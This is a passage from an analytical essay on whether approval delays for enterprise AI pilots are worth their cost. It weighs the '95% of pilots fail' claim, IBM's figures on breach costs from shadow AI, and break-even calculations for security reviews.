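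Waiting can be reasonable, because a company can learn from other people's pilots. Rakesh Jain of Mass General Brigham told the panel Gerut reported on that his hospital group was taking a wait-and-see approach. Large suppliers such as Salesforce and Workday were building their own agents, and the hospitals would build only what the suppliers left out. Jain chose to wait and could end the delay, unlike a team waiting for approval.

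### Do 95% of AI pilots fail?

Delaying a pilot does less harm if it would have failed anyway. If only one pilot in 20 succeeds, most of those 10,000 hours would not have been gained even without the delay.

The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail began with *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from NANDA, a project that grew out of the MIT Media Lab and designs protocols for AI agents. The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. Estrada (2025) reported in Fortune on 18 August that about 5% of pilot programmes achieved rapid revenue growth. According to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), published three days later, investors took the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, which wasn't quite what the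 researchers had found.

The summary of *The GenAI Divide* gives several versions of the claim, including that 95% of organisations get no return and that 5% of pilots extract millions in value. The data behind them seem to be in one chart, which shows the share of organisations that reached each stage.

| Stage | General-purpose tools, such as ChatGPT | Tools built for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
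| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

If these are shares of all the organisations, the 5% is out of a total that includes organisations that never tried a task-specific tool. Of those that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded (5 out of 20), compared with four in five for general-purpose tools. General-purpose tools are the closest to a low-risk pilot, so for ordinary assistants the chart shows nearly the opposite of the headline.

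Raynovich (2025) complains in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* that the chart doesn't make clear what the 5% is a share of. For 95% of pilots to have failed, each figure would have to be a share of the stage before it. Then only 0.6% of organisations (60% × 20% × 5%) would have succeeded, which is less than one of either the 52 organisations or the 153 leaders. But Challapally and colleagues describe several successful companies, so the figures must be shares of the whole sample. The 5% is then about three of the 52 organisations, and with so few the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 16%.

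The study also set a high bar for success. A task-specific tool counted as a success only if users or executives had reported a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor whom Raynovich quotes, points out that falling short of this is not the same as "zero returns". The research ran for six months, while large companies took nine months or longer to get from pilot to full use, so some pilots counted as failures may still have been running.

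Another result in the same report is hard to reconcile with its headline claim that 95% of pilots failed. Tools that companies developed with an outside partner reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for tools they built themselves. Both rates are far above 5%, so the results conflict unless deployment is a much easier standard to meet than success. Challapally and colleagues warn that their figures are only directionally accurate and that definitions of success varied.

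Raynovich's own evidence isn't much better. He argues that a 95% failure rate is impossible because his firm, Futuriom, has a database of more than 130 companies that cite gains from AI. But he admits that the database is a collection of successes, and 130 successes are compatible with thousands of failures.

S&P Global (2025) found that the average organisation in its research scrapped 46% of its trial projects before production, and that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives rose from 17% to 42%. Although that is a lot of abandoned work, a company runs a pilot to find out whether to continue, so stopping a bad one early is a good result.

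The expected loss from delay depends heavily on the failure rate chosen. If the 60-day wait holds up a 20-person pilot, and with it the later release to all 500 staff, the expected loss is the 10,000 hours multiplied by the chance that the pilot leads to a full release.

| Source of the success rate | Pilots that lead to full use | Expected loss from the delay |
|---|---|---|
| The 95% headline | 5% | 500 hours |
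| S&P Global's average | 54% | 5,400 hours |
| General-purpose tools in *The GenAI Divide* | 80% | 8,000 hours |

Approval seems to play a small part in why pilots stall. Challapally and colleagues call it a myth that legal, data and risk concerns are the main barriers to AI, and blame tools that don't learn or fit into the work. Users rated reluctance to adopt new tools and worries about output quality among the biggest barriers to scaling a pilot, and slow review isn't on the published list. But these ratings would miss any ideas that were dropped while waiting for approval, because those ideas never became pilots.

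### What unapproved tools add to the cost

Staff often don't wait for approval to use AI. *The GenAI Divide* reports that 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while workers at more than 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. The 90% figure includes companies where only a few workers do this, although the report's chart mislabels it as a share of employees.

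This gap doesn't show that slow approval caused the unapproved use. FinCo's staff did go back to unapproved tools when its committees took months, but people have other reasons too. One lawyer in *The GenAI Divide* kept drafting in ChatGPT because she found it better than her firm's $50,000 contract analysis tool. A faster review of that tool would not have changed her mind. Quick approval will reduce shadow AI only if it approves tools that staff want to use, and the most direct way to find those is to look at what they already use.

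#### The 670,000-dollar figure

People who argue that shadow AI is expensive often cite IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). For the report, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed people at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. Breaches cost an average of 4.74 million dollars at organisations with high levels of shadow AI and 4.07 million at those with little or none, a difference of 670,000 dollars.

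The report also gives a smaller figure for breaches that involved a shadow AI incident, which cost an average of $4.63 million, about $200,000 more than the average for all breaches. The larger figure compares kinds of company, so it also reflects everything else that differs between them. A company that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use may well be short of security staff too, and IBM found that breaches cost $1.57 million more at companies with a severe shortage than at the rest.

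In IBM's list of factors that raise the cost of a breach, shadow AI is associated with an extra 200,321 dollars and the adoption of AI tools in general with an extra 193,511 dollars. The difference is less than 7,000 dollars, so in this data the lack of approval seems to add almost nothing to the breach cost associated with AI use. These are correlations from a sample that IBM itself calls non-statistical, so they can't settle whether unapproved use makes breaches more expensive.

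Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report, reports that 43% of breached organisations had a security incident involving shadow AI, up from 20%. Those breaches cost an average of 5.39 million dollars, compared with 4.99 million for all breaches. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the same shadow AI figures and adds that more than one in five organisations with such incidents paid a regulatory fine.

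The overall average includes the 43% of breaches that involved shadow AI, so the other breaches must have cost an average of about $4.69 million, roughly $700,000 less than those with shadow AI. The same calculation for 2025 gives a gap of about $240,000, so the gap roughly tripled in a year. But IBM studies different companies each time, and staff who use AI for more of their work will also put more data into it.

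Strict approval became rarer over the same period. In 2025, 45% of the organisations with an AI policy had strict approval processes for AI deployments, and Emerging Europe reports 38% for 2026. Only 32% of organisations had a finished policy in 2026. If IBM again asked only those organisations, about 12% of all the organisations had strict approval, and at least seven in ten of the organisations with shadow AI incidents had no strict process for staff to avoid. Some of them may also have had no approved tool to offer, which would push staff to their own accounts as effectively as strict approval would.

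#### From a breach to an expected cost

IBM's figures cover only organisations that had a breach, so they can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely, and that limitation matters more than the 670,000 dollar figure.

Suppose the company has a 5% chance of a breach in a year, and its shadow AI rises from low to high during a 60-day delay (a quarter of a working year). If IBM's larger figure of 670,000 dollars is right, the delay adds 5% of that for a quarter of a year, or about 8,400 dollars in expected breach costs. If the unapproved tools also double the annual chance of a breach to 10%, the added cost rises to about 68,000 dollars, nearly as much as the lower estimate of lost work.

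A company can at least measure its own unapproved AI use. Emerging Europe suggests using network monitoring, browser data, sign-on logs and expense reports for AI subscriptions, and says that a written policy won't reveal when an analyst pastes customer records into a chatbot.

### When a review is worth the wait

A review is worth its delay if the incident it might prevent would cost more than *D*/*r*, where *D* is the cost of the delay and *r* is how much the review lowers the chance of the incident. If the delay costs 500,000 dollars and the review lowers the chance by one percentage point, the incident would have to cost more than 50 million dollars. At the lower estimate of 75,000 dollars for the delay, it would have to cost more than 7.5 million.

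The table gives the break-even point for other delays, assuming the same 500 staff and a reduction of one percentage point. The insurer that Grant Thornton advised closes reviews in 10 to 15 business days on average, while FinCo's low-risk prototype waited six months.

| Delay | Break-even incident if the tool saves 20 minutes a day | Break-even incident if it saves 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 working days | 1.7 million dollars | 250,000 dollars |
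| 15 working days | 12.5 million dollars | 1.9 million dollars |
| 60 working days | 50 million dollars | 7.5 million dollars |
| 125 working days (about six months) | 104 million dollars | 15.6 million dollars |

A low-risk tool seldom has even a 1% chance of causing a breach. If the summariser did have a 1% chance of causing a breach of average cost, $4.99 million, a perfect review would prevent an expected loss of only about $50,000. That is too little to justify a 60-day delay on either estimate of the tool's value. On the higher estimate, a two-day check would be worth doing if it removed at least a third of the risk, and on the lower one, a twentieth would be enough.

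Two days are enough to check for the most common weakness, a lack of proper access controls. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations with a breach of an AI model or application had this weakness. It was less common across all the organisations studied, but still only 40% used access controls on AI models and data. A reviewer can find out who may log in to the summariser, and what its account can read, without calling a meeting.

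The calculation also depends on what a company counts as the cost of an incident. IBM's average covers what a breach costs the organisation, such as investigations, fines and lost business, but not what customers lose when someone misuses their data. In 2025, 45% of the breached organisations said they would raise their prices, so customers can face higher prices on top of those losses. If the retailer included customers' losses, its estimate of the incident's cost would rise, which could justify a longer review.

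Most of a long approval delay does not reduce risk. If reviewers spend five days on a request that takes 60 days to come back, the other 55 days of waiting don't make the tool safer. By the two estimates, those 55 days cost the company about $69,000 to $458,000. People who favor strict review can support cutting the wait, because the five days of review would remain.

### When weak safeguards cause the delay

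Checking too little can also slow a company's adoption of AI. Managers who don't trust a tool will hold it back even if nobody has forbidden it, and employees may not use it once it's available. When distrust is the cause, a review can speed up adoption.

In January, the US standards agency requested information about the security of AI agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarise the responses in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, published in May. Commenters widely agreed that agents present novel security threats and that concerns about these threats are a barrier to adoption. They thought that basic cybersecurity practices still apply but need adapting for agents. They wanted the government to provide guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

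People who answer a government request about security probably worry about it more than most, so their agreement doesn't show how many companies have held back an agent for this reason. On the panel that Gerut reported, Dev Rishi of Rubrik, which sells security, also called security and governance the main obstacle to wider use of agents. He said this kept companies from moving from agents that look things up to agents that act. Kathleen Peters of Experian told the same panel that some executives want to know what they can fall back on if an agent invents an answer or the power fails.

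The disagreement with Challapally and colleagues, who think risk isn't the main barrier, is smaller than it looks. Much of their evidence is about chatbots and tools that help with a task, while the NIST commenters were discussing agents. Challapally and colleagues' interviewees also wanted clear data boundaries from suppliers. One would not risk mixing client data with somebody else's model, even with the supplier's assurance.

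A review of a low-risk tool would have to increase use by enough to make up for the wait. Suppose half of the 500 staff would use an unreviewed summariser, and a review that answers staff questions about customer data would persuade another 50. If each user saves 20 minutes a day, the extra users would save about 17 hours a day. During a five-day review, the first 250 users would lose 417 hours of savings, which the extra users would make up in five weeks. If a 60-day review persuaded the same 50 people, making up the lost time would take 15 months.
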